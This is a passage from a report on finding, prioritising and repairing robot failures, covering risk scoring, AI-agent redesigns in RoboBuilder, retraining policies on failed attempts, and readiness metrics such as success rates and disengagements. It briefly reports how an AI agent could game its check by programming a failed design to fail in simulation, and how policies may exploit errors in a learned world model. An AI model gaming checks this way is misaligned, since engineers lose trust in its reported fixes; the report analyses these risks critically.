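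These figures are not fully independent, because o4-mini, the language model that did the grouping, also judged whether the explanations and groups matched the experts'. The groups could also cover all eight modes even if many explanations were wrong, since each mode needs only one group that resembles it. If about two in five explanations of real failures are wrong, the groups may still be right, but their sizes are unreliable, and engineers would probably use those sizes to decide what to repair. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the models can produce plausible but incorrect explanations.

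In a more practical check that did not depend on a model's opinion, the researchers used the groups to decide where a simulated indoor robot needed more training data. Its failure rate fell from 46% to 18%, compared with 34% when they collected the same amount of data evenly. The groups had evidently identified where the robot struggled, though they could have done so without explaining why.

Wang and colleagues let their labelling models leave the cause of a failure open. The models labelled 5,272 failed attempts by the stage at which each went wrong, what visibly happened and why, and they had to support each cause with a moment in the video or an entry in the log. Of the 4,772 failures the researchers analysed, 47% have a cause no more specific than "control", and another 21% have no cause listed. A second model reviewed every label. People reviewed only earlier versions of the labels,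 and turned the errors they found into worked examples for the models. Labels this vague give an engineer little help in choosing a repair, but they are safer to act on than a confident guess from video, which would not reveal a cause such as a sensor's shut-off timer.

### Deciding what to repair first

Teams usually have more failures than they can repair at once, and working on the largest group first would favour common failures over dangerous ones. Failure mode and effects analysis is a standard way of bringing in severity. A team lists the ways in which each part or function could fail, ideally before any trial, and writes down the causes, the effects and the checks that might catch each failure. It then gives each failure mode three scores, usually from 1 to 10, and multiplies them:

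risk priority number = severity × occurrence × detection

A high detection score means that the failure is hard to catch before it does harm. The team normally starts with the highest numbers.

Kolhar (2026), in *We know how to build smarter robots*, points out a flaw in this formula. A catastrophic failure that scores 10 for severity and 1 for each of the other two factors gets the same total, 10, as an almost harmless failure that scores 1, 1 and 10. A detection score of 1 could justify the catastrophic failure's low total, because it means that existing checks will almost certainly catch the failure, but that score is a guess if nobody has yet seen the failure.

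The problem also arises when scores are not exactly tied. Here are plausible scores for the invented delivery robot from the first section, next to each failure mode's share of the risk calculated there.

| Failure mode | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Risk priority number | Share of risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clips the kerb and tips over | 5 | 5 | 3 | 75 | 4% |
| Stalls in front of the ramp | 2 | 9 | 3 | 54 | 9% |
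| Rolls off the kerb into a cyclist's path | 10 | 1 | 5 | 50 | 87% |

The failure mode that accounts for most of the risk ranks last because the ten-point scales compress very large differences into small ones. Hitting a cyclist was 100,000 times as severe as a stall in the original estimate, but only five times as severe on the ten-point scale. The scores are rankings, but multiplying them treats them as quantities.

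Kolhar, who tests humanoids at Figure AI and was writing in a personal capacity, recommends two additions that he and a co-author had proposed in an earlier paper. One is a risk priority matrix, which usually plots severity against likelihood. The team decides how to handle the failures in each cell, so it can require action on every catastrophic failure, however rare. The other is a hazard and operability study, in which a team goes through each function and asks what would happen if it came too late, too strongly, in reverse or not at all. For the delivery robot, the team might ask what would happen if a stop command arrived too late, after the front wheels had left the kerb.

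Both additions seem worthwhile, but Kolhar bases his case on the arithmetic and does not compare teams that use these methods with teams that don't. People still have to estimate severity for the matrix and think of the hazards for the study. He warns that such judgments are harder to make about neural networks, whose failures depend heavily on context.

### RoboBuilder's redesigns

In *RoboBuilder*, Nehme, Nam and colleagues (2026) had AI agents do the diagnosis and redesign. Four models designed small robots from toy-style bricks, motors and 3D-printed parts to cross obstacles such as a wall, a rope or a row of bumps. The MIT researchers hand-built the designs that passed in simulation and filmed them on a real course. The robots follow a fixed sequence of motor commands and sense nothing, so they are simpler than the autonomous robots in the rest of this report, but the process of repairing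 them is similar and unusually well documented.

The first simulator used public data about the parts, and none of the 15 robots that passed in it crossed the real course in 44 tries. Claude Opus 5.5 then asked for bench measurements and adjusted the simulator to match them and the videos. One kind of pin, for example, held less than a fifth of the load it could hold in the first simulator. Of the designs that passed in the improved simulator at the two easier difficulty levels, 73% also crossed the real course.

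Each failure at those levels went back to the model that had designed the robot. Before running any new simulation, the model had to write a failure record with a timeline of at least five events for each filmed try, a description of what every motor was doing, and at least three differences between the video and the simulation. It also had to explain why the tries differed and which part was involved. Writing the record first makes it harder for the model to choose a convenient redesign and then fit a diagnosis to it.

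The model then classified the failure as a design flaw, a gap in the simulator, or an error by the people who built or operated the robot. A design flaw calls for a change to the design, but a badly assembled robot only needs to be rebuilt, and redesigning it would hide the assembly error. If a gap in the simulator isn't corrected, the next design may fail in the same way.

One of Opus 5.5's robots had spoked wheels that crossed the bumps in simulation but spun against a ridge in reality. After watching the video, Opus 5.5 lowered the simulated friction between hard plastic and the bumps from 0.387 to 0.30, and the simulated robot then failed as the real one had. Opus 5.5 replaced the spoked wheels with rotating legs driven through a worm gear, and the new robot crossed the real bumps.

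The researchers kept such corrections small. A model could change two existing settings, add one and alter up to 150 lines of code, and it had to cite evidence from the video. It could not write a rule that applied only to a particular robot, part or course. The main test was that the failed design must now fail in simulation, and without that restriction a model could pass by programming the design to fail.

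That test is still rather weak, because too little motor power might also have made the wheels stall. The researchers accept that other settings might fit the videos too. To allow for this, the models could give a range for any uncertain setting. A redesign then had to pass at least three of five simulations that used values from those ranges and also varied the motors' speed, strength and starting position.

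| Model | Failed designs | Redesigns built | Crossed the real course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Total | 19 | 18 | 14 |

Fourteen of the 18 redesigns crossed the real course. Nehme and colleagues instead report a fall from 18 failures to five, because they exclude one Sonnet design that had not officially passed in simulation. By their count, the share of designs passing in simulation that also crossed the real course rose from 73% to 93%.

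Some of the improvement may be luck. Each robot had up to three tries and needed to succeed only once. A robot that crosses 30% of the time would fail all three tries about a third of the time, and would then pass a new set of three about two-thirds of the time without any change to its design. Rebuilding a few failed designs unchanged would show how much luck contributed. Luck probably doesn't explain all of the improvement. In nine cases the original robot had got partway across. In seven of these the model replaced the mechanism, for instance swapping wheels for legs, and all seven redesigns crossed.

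It is also unclear how much the simulator corrections contributed. Nehme and colleagues attribute most of the gain to redesigning after watching the failure, but they did not test the redesign and the corrections separately. They also did not check each correction against their other videos, as they had when first improving the simulator. Such a regression test would have taken fairly little effort. If lowering the friction was correct, robots that crossed the real bumps should still cross them in the corrected simulation.

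The redesigned robots had to cross only the obstacle they had failed to cross before, which is much easier than repairing a robot that must also do other tasks. When the researchers asked each model for one robot that could cross all ten obstacles at the easiest level, the best robot crossed six on the real courses, although every model had solved at least nine of them separately in simulation. A robot needs a high chassis for the bumps, for example, and a narrow one for the bridge, so anyone who repaired it for the bumps would need to test it on the bridge again.

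### Near misses and operator errors

This process starts with somebody noticing a failure and recording it. People often overlook or fail to record near misses, in which something goes wrong but does no harm. If Sentry's operators had reported only aborted dives, they would have left out 168 of the 192 dives on which something went wrong. Many of those 168 were harmless changes of plan, but engineers can't identify the dangerous ones without a record of them.

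Near misses matter most for rare catastrophes. Suppose the delivery robot rolls off the kerb 50 times for every time a cyclist is in the way. The 50,000-crossing trial in the first section would almost certainly miss the cyclist failure mode, but it would have a 92% chance of including at least one roll off the kerb. If the operator lifts the robot back onto the pavement and carries on without recording the event, the team loses its best warning, and the failure mode keeps its occurrence score of 1.

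The rules for scoring trials can have the same effect. Wang and colleagues' labels ignore mistakes that the robot later corrected. In RoboBuilder, a robot that fell off twice and crossed on its third try counted as a success, so its falls did not go back to the model for redesign. Both rules are reasonable for measuring whether a robot can do a task, but they discard information about how close it came to failing. Automatic recovery can also have this effect, because if a program restarts itself in a second, people may see no reason to open the log.

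Operator errors are hard to see in a robot's logs because the robot may have done exactly what it was told. On some Sentry dives, the planned survey points were not the places the scientists wanted to study, and the vehicle could follow such a plan without recording a fault. The mistake is recorded only if someone reports it, and the operators who write the dive reports may have made it themselves. They might leave it out because they are embarrassed, fear blame, or never noticed it.

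Kolhar recommends that when a robot is learning from people's corrections, teams record, tag and review every human intervention, since each may indicate a weakness in the control policy. This advice would suit most trials. Software can log when a person takes over, so this part of the record need not depend on anyone's willingness to report. Somebody still has to write down why they took over, preferably on the same day, because the log entry can be identical whether the operator rescued the robot or pressed the wrong button.

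## Training a robot's control policy on its failed attempts

When a learned control policy fails, engineers may know exactly what went wrong but have no part or line of code to change. The policy is a neural network whose behaviour comes from its training data, so they usually have to retrain it on data that covers the failure.

Most such policies are first trained by imitation. People steer the robot through a task many times by remote control, and the network learns which movements went with which camera images. Skilled operators seldom make mistakes, so the recordings rarely show how to recover from one. Suppose a robot has learned from such recordings to put a mug in a cupboard, but it grips the mug off centre and the mug tilts, which never happened in the recordings. The robot's next movement is partly a guess and may tilt the mug further, leading to an even less familiar state. If a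 policy had a 1% chance of making a mistake at each of 100 steps and could never recover, it would complete only about 37% of its attempts.

The drone's 11,500 crashes also provided examples of failure that recordings of good flying lacked. A robot arm usually needs to learn what to do instead, as well as what fails. It can learn this from a person, a score, a simulator or another robot that succeeded.

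### Corrections and scored attempts

To collect corrections, an operator watches the robot run its own policy and takes over when the robot goes wrong. The network then trains on recordings of what the operator did. These recordings start from states that the policy gets into, which demonstrations tend to miss.

In *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), researchers used corrections to train two-armed AgiBot robots on five tabletop tasks, such as folding a T-shirt and packing a phone into its box. Policies trained only on demonstrations succeeded 36.3% of the time on average, and corrections collected across many robots raised this to 81.0%. Some of that gain may come simply from having more data. When only one robot supplied the corrections, success on the harder tasks could fall below its starting level. The researchers suspect the policy had adapted too closely to one robot's surroundings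 and one operator's habits.

In *π*0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) give several reasons why human corrections are unlikely to fix everything. Taking over from the robot disrupts its run, even experts vary in how well they correct it, and corrections do little for subtler qualities such as speed. The Physical Intelligence researchers therefore combined corrections with reinforcement learning, in which a robot learns from the scores of its own attempts. Their method, RECAP, trains a vision-language-action model, a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements.

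A person labels each attempt as a success or a failure. The robot loses one point for every time step, plus a large penalty if the attempt fails. A second network, called the value function, learns to predict how many points the robot still has to lose. In a run that is going well, this is roughly the number of steps left. The software then calculates the *advantage* of each action:

advantage = points scored over the next few steps + predicted value afterwards − predicted value before

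Suppose the value function predicts that a robot making espresso has 100 steps left, a value of −100. If it predicts 90 steps left after ten more steps, the advantage is −10 − 90 + 100 = 0, because the robot has made the expected progress. If the robot instead fumbles the coffee holder during those ten steps and the prediction rises to 300 steps left, the advantage is −210. The calculation can identify the seconds in which the attempt went wrong, even though a person labelled only the attempt as a whole.

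The policy trains on both good and bad actions, with an extra text input that reads "Advantage: positive" for actions whose advantage is above a threshold and "Advantage: negative" for the others. During operation, engineers set this input to positive so that the policy favours the better actions. Human corrections always get the positive label, which Amin and colleagues consider reasonable if experts always make good corrections.

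On some of the hardest tasks, RECAP more than doubled completions per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. One robot made espresso for 13 hours straight. The final model learned from both corrections and scored attempts, so these results don't show how much each contributed.

*Learning from Fleet Experience* reports less success with its own version of RECAP. On phone packaging, the success rate fell from 79.2% to 75.0% after one round of training, a difference that could be chance in 120 trials. This is weak evidence against RECAP, because the researchers started from an older model and were comparing RECAP with their own method. But it suggests that the gains depend on the details of the set-up.

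### Simulated variants of one failure

A large network learns little from a single failure, and provoking more failures in the real world could damage the robot or its surroundings. In *Fail2Progress*, Huang, Alvina and colleagues (2025) used one real failure to generate a batch of simulated scenes. They used these scenes to retrain a model that predicts the effect of each skill, such as pushing or placing an object, rather than the control policy itself. A planner uses this model to choose a sequence of skills.

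In one test, a robot had to put capsules into cups and arrange the cups on another table. It failed because its model did not predict that the capsules would move with the cups. After each skill, the robot checks for such failures by comparing the relations it expected between objects, such as one being above another, with those it observes. When it detects a failure, it rebuilds the scene in simulation using simple shapes and repeats the skill there. If the simulated result matches the real one, the robot attributes the failure to its model's prediction, which retraining can correct. Otherwise, it attributes the failure to a mismatch between the simulation and reality, which this method does not try to repair.

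To correct a prediction, the software generates 20 scenes that keep the relations between objects from before the real failure but change the objects' positions. It chooses actions for which the model's predictions are least certain. Training on these scenes raised the success rate in simulation from 11% to 86%. Adding 20 untargeted examples raised it only to 13%, and adding 2,000 raised it to 16%, so the choice of examples mattered much more than their number. The physical robot succeeded in around 80% of trials, with ten trials for each number of objects.

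These are large gains, but a robot that succeeds only 11% of the time has a problem that occurs often and consistently. Engineers can find such a problem quickly and can easily check whether they have fixed it.

### Retrieving successful behaviour

A fleet's data may already contain the right response to one robot's failure if another robot succeeded from nearly the same position. *Learning from Fleet Experience* stopped collecting human actions for training after the correction stage. Operators still monitored safety, reset the scene and labelled each run as a success or a failure.

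When a run failed, the software took up to three seconds of camera images and joint positions from shortly before the end. It searched the fleet's successful runs for similar stretches, allowing for differences in speed, and selected the ten closest. It then added a second to both ends of each stretch and trained the policy on those actions more often. It used the failed actions only for the search and never trained the policy to imitate them.

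With 96 robots collecting data, the success rate on phone packaging rose from 79.2% to 98.3%. Failures fell from 25 to two in 120 trials, on two robots that had supplied no training data. With 16 robots collecting data, the success rate reached 86.7%. Using the failures to choose which successful runs to train on clearly helped. When the researchers switched off this retrieval step and chose successful runs at random, the success rate was 64.2%, lower than before this stage of training.

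The method also needed a lot of data. With only eight robots, the policy got worse at packaging phones and assembling a stool. Each robot collected data for the same length of time, so a larger fleet always produced both more data and more varied data, and the experiment can't separate the effects of quantity and variety.

Searching only the last few seconds could also miss the cause. Packing a phone takes two to three minutes, and a manual put in crooked at the start can keep the lid from closing at the end. The software may then retrieve good examples of closing a lid instead of examples of placing the manual. If no robot has succeeded from a similar state, the software has nothing useful to retrieve.

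### Avoiding a failure and recovering from it

In *RoboCoEvo*, Qi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent, GPT-6 Astra, to find failures and produce corrections, working entirely in simulation. For each household task, the agent reviewed 20 failed runs and grouped those that had stalled at the same step in the same way. In one group, the robot stood at closed drawers with both hands full.

For each group, the agent wrote a *detector*, a program that checks the recording of a run for a sequence of conditions. For the drawers, the sequence might be that both hands are full, the robot reaches a closed drawer, and the drawer stays closed. The detector marks where the sequence first appears. It can also mark an earlier moment when the robot could still have avoided the failure.

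To collect recovery data, the agent returned the simulator to these moments and wrote a second program to complete the step. The researchers accepted a recovery program only if it worked in at least 70% of cases set aside for testing. They then ran it from every detected moment and from copies with the robot or objects moved slightly. They added only the successful recoveries to the training data, mixed equally with the original demonstrations so that retraining would not erase what the policy had learned from them. The retrained robot worked without the agent's help.

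Qi and colleagues reported how often the targeted failures occurred separately from how often the robot recovered unaided. These are the results before and after the first round of training, using the same detectors:

| Set of simulated tasks | Runs with a targeted failure | Failures followed by unaided recovery | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEHAVIOR-1K (long household tasks) | 73% → 69% | 28% → 44% | 23% → 29% |
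| RoboTwin (two-armed tabletop tasks) | 29% → 16% | 18% → 54% | 79% → 90% |
| RoboCasa (kitchen tasks) | 30% → 22% | 35% → 46% | 79% → 88% |

On BEHAVIOR-1K, the targeted failures were almost as common after training as before. Most of the improvement came from the robot recovering more often.

A success rate doesn't show whether a robot is failing less often or recovering more often. Suppose a robot drops what it is carrying in 40 of 100 runs and recovers in ten of them, so 30 runs fail. If training raises the number of recoveries to 30, only ten runs fail. The success rate rises from 70% to 90%, but the robot drops things just as often as before. That may be acceptable if it is carrying a sponge, but if it drops hot soup on someone, the harm is done before the robot can begin to recover.

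The lower failure counts on RoboTwin are also uncertain, because the original detectors identified the correct failure mode in 94% of the old policy's failed runs but in only 60% of the retrained policy's. Some of the missed failures were probably new modes, while others may have been old modes in a form that the detectors no longer recognised. The agent revised the detectors for a second round, which restored their accuracy. The success rate then rose further on all three sets of tasks, but the new failure counts are not comparable with the old ones.

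### Failures that training misses

All of these methods require that a failure occurs and that a person or system detects it and scores it correctly. In the fleet study, if an operator labelled a failed run as a success, the robots would start imitating it.

The definition of success matters just as much. In one of their laundry tests, Amin and colleagues counted a folded T-shirt as a success only if its collar faced up, because they wanted to see whether RECAP could remove the robot's habit of leaving it face down. If face-down collars had also counted, training would not have discouraged them. A robot that folds the shirt but knocks a glass off the table may also be scored as fully successful. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, recommends reporting recoveries, human interventions and safety incidents alongside the success rate. Such reports would help people notice the broken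 glass, but the policy won't learn from the accident unless the score includes it.

Rare failures can have little or no effect on training even when the labels are correct. The 96 robots completed 9,834 runs in one working day. A failure that occurs on average once in 10,000 runs would have a 37% chance of not appearing that day. If it did appear, the extra training priority it received would soon fade, because the software multiplies existing priorities by 0.88 each time it processes another failure. After 20 more failures, about 8% of that extra priority would remain. The researchers designed the system to concentrate on recurring failures, which is a sensible way to raise the success rate but deals poorly with rare catastrophes.

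RoboCoEvo has a similar bias. A failure mode that causes one in 100 failures has only an 18% chance of appearing among the 20 the agent reviews.

### Repairs that cause new failures

Retraining can cause the side effects that regression tests are meant to catch. Qi and colleagues tested several kinds of extra data, adding about nine or ten hours each time, on a task in which a robot puts drink cans in a bin.

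| Extra training data | Average share of goals met | Successful runs out of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | 17 |
| More successful runs | 64% | 14 |
| Recoveries, with a separate program for each failed run | 27% | 8 |
| Recoveries, with one program for each failure mode | 76% | 20 |
| The same, plus altered copies of the failures | 84% | 23 |

Writing a separate recovery for each failed run cut the robot's successes from 17 in 40 runs to eight in 40. Qi and colleagues think this is because different agents solved similar problems in different ways, which gave the policy inconsistent examples. In samples of this size, the smaller differences between versions could be due to chance, but this drop probably isn't.

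Fixing one failure can expose a later one. In a meat-canning task, the robot initially failed to get the jar out of the cabinet in 51% of runs. After one round of training, this fell to 12%, but the share of runs that got stuck opening the lid rose from 24% to 40% because more runs reached that step. After two rounds, most runs got as far as the sausage, but the robot had still not completed the task once.

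*RoboRSI* (Wen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) limited the side effects of repairs by storing a robot's skills as code, which AI agents could revise one at a time. In one run, a household robot held a wrapper over the correct bin without letting go. The agents traced the problem to an earlier movement, when the arm had reached the right position but the software had reported a miss, and the robot had used up its attempts trying to correct the supposed error. They changed only the skill for placing objects, then checked the new code against recordings of the four most recent runs and the existing regression tests.

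This is easier to check than a retrained network, although a recording can't show how the scene would have changed if the robot had acted differently. Progress over the 104 physical runs was also uneven. The robot placed only one object in a later run, after it had completed whole clean-ups in earlier ones.

### Learning from near misses

A company can't repeat a fatal accident to collect more training data, but one alternative is to train on near misses. Operators' corrections often provide these, because a person who takes over in time both signals the danger and shows a better response. The drone researchers also used near misses when they counted every pilot takeover as a collision. RoboCoEvo applies the same idea without a person, by using earlier moments from which the robot could still avoid a failure. However, Qi and colleagues did not test these moments separately from the later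 recoveries, so it is unknown how much the moments contributed.

Near misses help to prevent a catastrophe only if the robot learns to avoid them. The invented delivery robot, for example, sometimes rolls off the kerb. If engineers trained it only to climb back onto the pavement, it would complete more deliveries, but it would still roll into the road just as often and put cyclists in the same danger. To reduce that danger, they would need to train it to stop before the edge, and to measure how often it crosses the edge as well as how often it recovers.

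The other main option is to train on simulated variants of real failures, because engineers can repeat a simulated collision as often as they like. Fail2Progress shows that one real failure can be enough to start from, though the failure it used was common and harmless. Its failure categories also don't account for human disturbances or broken hardware, and many serious accidents would involve one or the other.

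The simulation can be misleading too. *Physical AI* warns that when a robot trains in a learned world model (a network that predicts how its surroundings will respond), the policy may exploit the model's errors and appear to perform better than it does. For example, a delivery robot might appear to avoid cyclists when it has only learned where simulated cyclists never ride. Engineers would still need to test the robot at a physical kerb, with a dummy on a bicycle.

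## Metrics that count failures, interventions and successes

After engineers repair or retrain a robot, they need to know whether it has improved and whether it can safely move to a less protected stage of testing or use, such as outside the simulator, off the test track or without an operator watching. They use measurements called *readiness metrics* to help them decide. Five of these metrics are common.

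| Metric | Formula | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| Task success rate | successful attempts ÷ all attempts | Comparing two control policies |
| Recovery rate | failures the robot corrects unaided ÷ all failures | Deciding how much supervision a robot needs |
| Mean time between failures | operating hours ÷ failures | Planning missions, repairs and spare parts |
| Distance between interventions | distance travelled ÷ interventions | Tracking the progress of a test car |
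| Probability of losing the vehicle | 1 − probability of surviving the mission | Deciding whether to send an underwater vehicle beneath ice |

Any of these can improve without the robot becoming safer.

### Success rates and luck

Suppose a robot puts a mug in a cupboard in 12 of 20 attempts, and in 14 of 20 after retraining. The rise from 60% to 70% may be noise. Two copies of a policy with a true success rate of 65% would differ by at least two successes in about 62% of such comparisons. Even if the true rates were 60% and 70%, the worse policy would score higher about one time in five.

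A confidence interval shows how uncertain a measured rate is. Researchers calculate a 95% interval by a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of experiments. For success rates they often use the Wilson interval, which *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) gives as

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

where p is the observed success rate, n is the number of attempts and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For the mug robot, this gives 39% to 78% before retraining and 48% to 85% after it. A simpler textbook formula, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), breaks down at the extremes. If a robot succeeds in ten of ten attempts, the simple formula gives an interval of zero width, as though the robot could never fail. The Wilson interval runs from 72% to 100%.

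It is better to test the difference between two policies directly than to check whether their intervals overlap, as people often do, because an overlap can hide a real difference. In *Noise-Invariant Spatial Encoding for 3D Manipulation Policies under Depth Corruption* (2026), one policy removed the lid of a laboratory dish in 20 of 30 attempts and another in 10 of 30. Their intervals, 49% to 81% and 19% to 51%, overlap slightly, but if the two policies were equally good, a gap that large would appear only about 2% of the time.

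Detecting a ten-point difference takes far more attempts. If the true rates are 60% and 70%, engineers would need about 356 attempts with each policy to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, while accepting a 5% chance of a false alarm.

The interval accounts only for chance and assumes that the attempts are independent. If an operator puts the mug in the same place every time, 30 attempts may provide little more information than a few. A success rate also gives every failure the same weight, whether the robot misses the mug or drops it on someone's foot.

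### Stopping a comparison early

At three minutes per attempt, 356 attempts with each of two policies would take about 36 hours. An engineer might prefer to run 20 and add more if the results are unclear, but each extra look is another chance to be misled by luck. This is how the robot in an earlier section saw its chance of passing rise from 21% to 50% over three batches. A sequential test accounts for repeated looks in advance, so engineers can check the results after every trial.

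Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, describe STEP, a test for comparing two robot policies. The engineer first sets the maximum number of trials and the acceptable risk of wrongly declaring the new policy better. After each pair of trials, one with each policy, the two success counts determine whether the test stops in favour of one policy or continues. The test spreads the permitted risk over the whole sequence, so only a large lead can end the comparison early. If the evidence is still weak after the last trial, the test ends without declaring either policy better. STEP needed up to 32% fewer trials than earlier sequential tests.

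STEP counts only successes and failures, so a robot that finishes 90% of a task scores the same as one that never moves. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, therefore developed N-SCORE, which accepts partial credit. Each attempt gets a score from 0 to 1, and the evidence that the new policy is better starts at 1. After each pair of attempts, the software calculates

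new evidence = old evidence × (1 + ξ × (new policy's score − old policy's score))

The factor ξ (xi) lies between 0 and 1, and the software adjusts it using earlier results. For a 5% risk of error, the test stops when the evidence reaches 20. The evidence starts at 1 and, if the new policy is no better, doesn't grow on average, so it has at most a one in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, however often anyone checks. With ξ fixed at 0.5, each pair in which only the new policy succeeds multiplies the evidence by 1.5. Eight such pairs, with none in which only the other policy succeeds, would be enough to stop the test.

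On data from more than 4,500 physical and 2,000 simulated runs, N-SCORE needed up to 70% fewer trials than tests with a fixed number of trials, and up to 50% fewer than sequential tests that used only successes and failures. Policies that perform similarly still need many trials to compare. Someone also has to decide how much partial credit each part of a task earns. A robot that carries soup across the room and drops it at the table might score 90%, although most people would consider that worse than not moving the soup at all.

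### Recovery rates

Partial credit can hide mistakes that a robot made and then corrected, so engineers may also report the recovery rate. Qi and colleagues used it to show that most of their robot's improvement on long household tasks came from better recovery.

A robot's recovery rate can rise because it makes more mistakes that are easy to correct. Suppose it drops something in ten of 100 runs and picks it up again in five of them, a recovery rate of 50%. After an update weakens its grip on light objects, it also drops something in 30 other runs and retrieves it every time. Its recovery rate is now 35 out of 40, or 88%, and its success rate is still 95%, but it drops things four times as often. Engineers need to report how often failures happen alongside the recovery rate, especially if a falling object could hit someone.

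### Hours between failures

Success rates and recovery rates suit tasks with a clear beginning and end. For a robot that works continuously, engineers often divide its operating hours by its number of failures. Carlson and Murphy (2003), in *Reliability analysis of mobile robots*, did this for 13 robots from three manufacturers over two years. The robots averaged eight hours between failures and were available less than half the time. If availability means working time divided by the sum of working time and time out of action, as it usually does, the average failure put a robot out of action for more than eight hours.

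*How UGVs Physically Fail in the Field* (Carlson and Murphy, 2005) combines ten studies of ground robots in military trials and urban search and rescue, including the response at the World Trade Center. The mean time between failures ranged from 6 to 20 hours. In one study, half the failures came from the parts robots use to move or handle things, while in another, 54% came from the control system. *Analysis of How Mobile Robots Fail in the Field* (Carlson, 2004) explains that this range depends on what counts as a failure. A designer could improve the figure considerably by adopting a stricter definition of failure.

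These robots were less autonomous than many later ones. Common causes of failure included short wireless range and too little bandwidth for video, which matter most when a person is driving the robot remotely.

*Learning from Fleet Experience*, a more recent paper, reports 30 faults on 22 of its 96 tabletop robots during their working day. If each robot was in use for about eight hours, that is one fault every 26 robot-hours, only a little better than the top of the older range, even though these robots worked indoors at tables. Repairs may have improved more than reliability, since the 19 faults that began with a computer or network problem lasted a median of 15 minutes. The count covers only equipment faults, so it leaves out runs in which a working robot failed to pack a phone properly. The faults were also unevenly spread, with none on 74 of the robots and all nine hardware faults on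 just six.

If failures arrive at a constant rate, the probability of a robot running for t hours without one is e^(−t/m), where m is the mean time between failures. A robot with a mean of eight hours therefore has a 78% chance of completing a two-hour shift without a failure but only a 37% chance of completing an eight-hour one, although readers can easily mistake the mean for a guarantee of eight trouble-free hours.

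A very long mean time between failures can also be misread as evidence of how a robot will perform after years of use. *The fake news about robots and their reliability* (Sickler, 2019) reports that makers of industrial robots claim 40,000 to 100,000 hours between failures. A hundred thousand hours is more than 11 years of continuous work, but a much shorter test can produce that figure. If a thousand new arms ran for 100 hours each and had one failure in total, the mean would be 100,000 hours, but the test would not measure how the gears wear in year five. Sickler, who worked for the robotics vendor Tend.ai, also warns that workcells, meaning a robot and the equipment around it, may be less reliable than their users want.

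### Miles between interventions

When a person supervises the robot, engineers can count interventions instead of failures. *Habilis-β* (2026), which describes a robot control policy, divides the length of a continuous run by the number of interventions. An idle robot would score very well on this measure, so *Habilis-β* pairs it with the number of tasks completed per hour.

The usual intervention metric for test cars is miles driven per disengagement. Until 2026, California required companies with test permits to report their disengagements every year. The reports had to include any deactivation of autonomous mode, even routine and precautionary ones, according to the *Final Statement of Reasons* in which the state's Department of Motor Vehicles explains its new rules.

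Waymo reported one disengagement per 11,017 miles in 2018, compared with one per 5,595 in 2017. The number of disengagements still rose from about 63 to about 110, because the cars drove more than three times as far. The company said disengagements would occur whenever it entered new territory or introduced new skills, and that this was good because they revealed problems to solve.

A company could also lower its disengagement rate by avoiding new territory. Suppose its cars have one disengagement per 10,000 miles on motorways and one per 500 miles in city centres. If it splits its driving equally between the two, it will have about 1.05 disengagements per 1,000 miles. If it moves to 90% motorway driving, the rate falls to 0.29 with the same software.

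A more dangerous way for a company to lower the count is to tell its test drivers to wait longer before they take over. The car would usually recover on its own and the record would look better, but the driver would have less time to act when the car didn't recover. *Physical AI* makes the general point that withholding necessary help from a robot can undermine safety.

Comparisons between companies were even harder to interpret. Automotive World gives one year's disengagement rates as 0.076 per 1,000 miles for Waymo, 0.082 for Cruise and 38.8 for Lyft. The difference between Waymo and Cruise could easily be due to chance. Lyft's rate was about 500 times Waymo's, but Lyft drove only 42,930 miles, compared with Waymo's 1.45 million. A reader can't tell how much of the gap came from the software without knowing where the cars drove and when the drivers took over.

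California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced new rules on 28 April 2026. They ended disengagement reporting and made the following changes:

- When a test driver is aboard, companies report each month every time the driver took over because of a system failure, which means a malfunction or degradation that prevented the system from driving reliably. They give the time, the place and the underlying cause in plain language.
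- When no driver is aboard, they report immobilisations, in which the system stops driving and leaves the car stuck.
- They report monthly mileage separately for testing with and without a driver.
- They report hard braking on roads with a speed limit of at least 35 miles per hour. An event counts if the car slows by at least 3 metres per second and brakes at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second.
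- They send the state the crash reports they already owe the federal safety regulator, for crashes in California.

Companies had 120 days from the rules' effective date to start reporting system failures, immobilisations, mileage and braking. Land Line's *California DMVs adopt new AV rules* adds that some other provisions applied immediately.

Car companies had pressed for the change to system failures. Their argument that many disengagements are weak evidence about safety seems right, but they must now judge what counts as a system failure. If a car's sensors and computers are all working but its software misjudges a pedestrian's path, a company could argue that nothing malfunctioned, so a driver who took over did not do so because of a system failure. The list of causes in the new reports includes weather and the actions of other road users, which suggests that the department intends a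 broader reading. Whether companies report such cases will depend largely on how the department enforces the definition.

The braking rule leaves out residential streets with a limit of 25 miles per hour, where a child is more likely to run out from between parked cars. The department argues that unexpected braking is more likely to cause a collision on faster roads, and that counting harmless stops would mislead the public. Both concerns are reasonable, but hard braking can also be a sign of a near miss, and the state will lose that warning on slow streets.

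### Measuring improvement over time

Engineers repair the robot as they test it, but all these averages assume that it stays the same. A mean over the whole programme therefore mixes early failures, many of them since repaired, with recent ones. A *reliability growth* model estimates how quickly the failure rate is falling as repairs take effect.

The best-known one is the Crow-AMSAA model. Larry Crow developed it in the 1970s at the US Army's Materiel Systems Analysis Activity, building on James Duane's observation that cumulative failures often follow a straight line when plotted against operating time on logarithmic scales. The model is

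N(t) = λt^β

where N(t) is the expected number of failures by time t. Here λ (lambda) sets the overall scale and isn't a failure rate, as it was in the risk formula of the first section. The exponent β (beta) shows the trend. If β is below 1, failures are becoming less frequent, if it is 1 their rate is constant, and if it is above 1 the robot is getting worse.

If λ = 0.5 and β = 0.6, with time in hours, then after 1,000 hours N = 0.5 × 1,000^0.6, or about 32 failures. Dividing 1,000 hours by the unrounded total gives a cumulative mean of about 32 hours between failures.

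To find the current mean, engineers need the failure rate at that moment, which is the slope of the curve:

failure rate at t = λβt^(β − 1)

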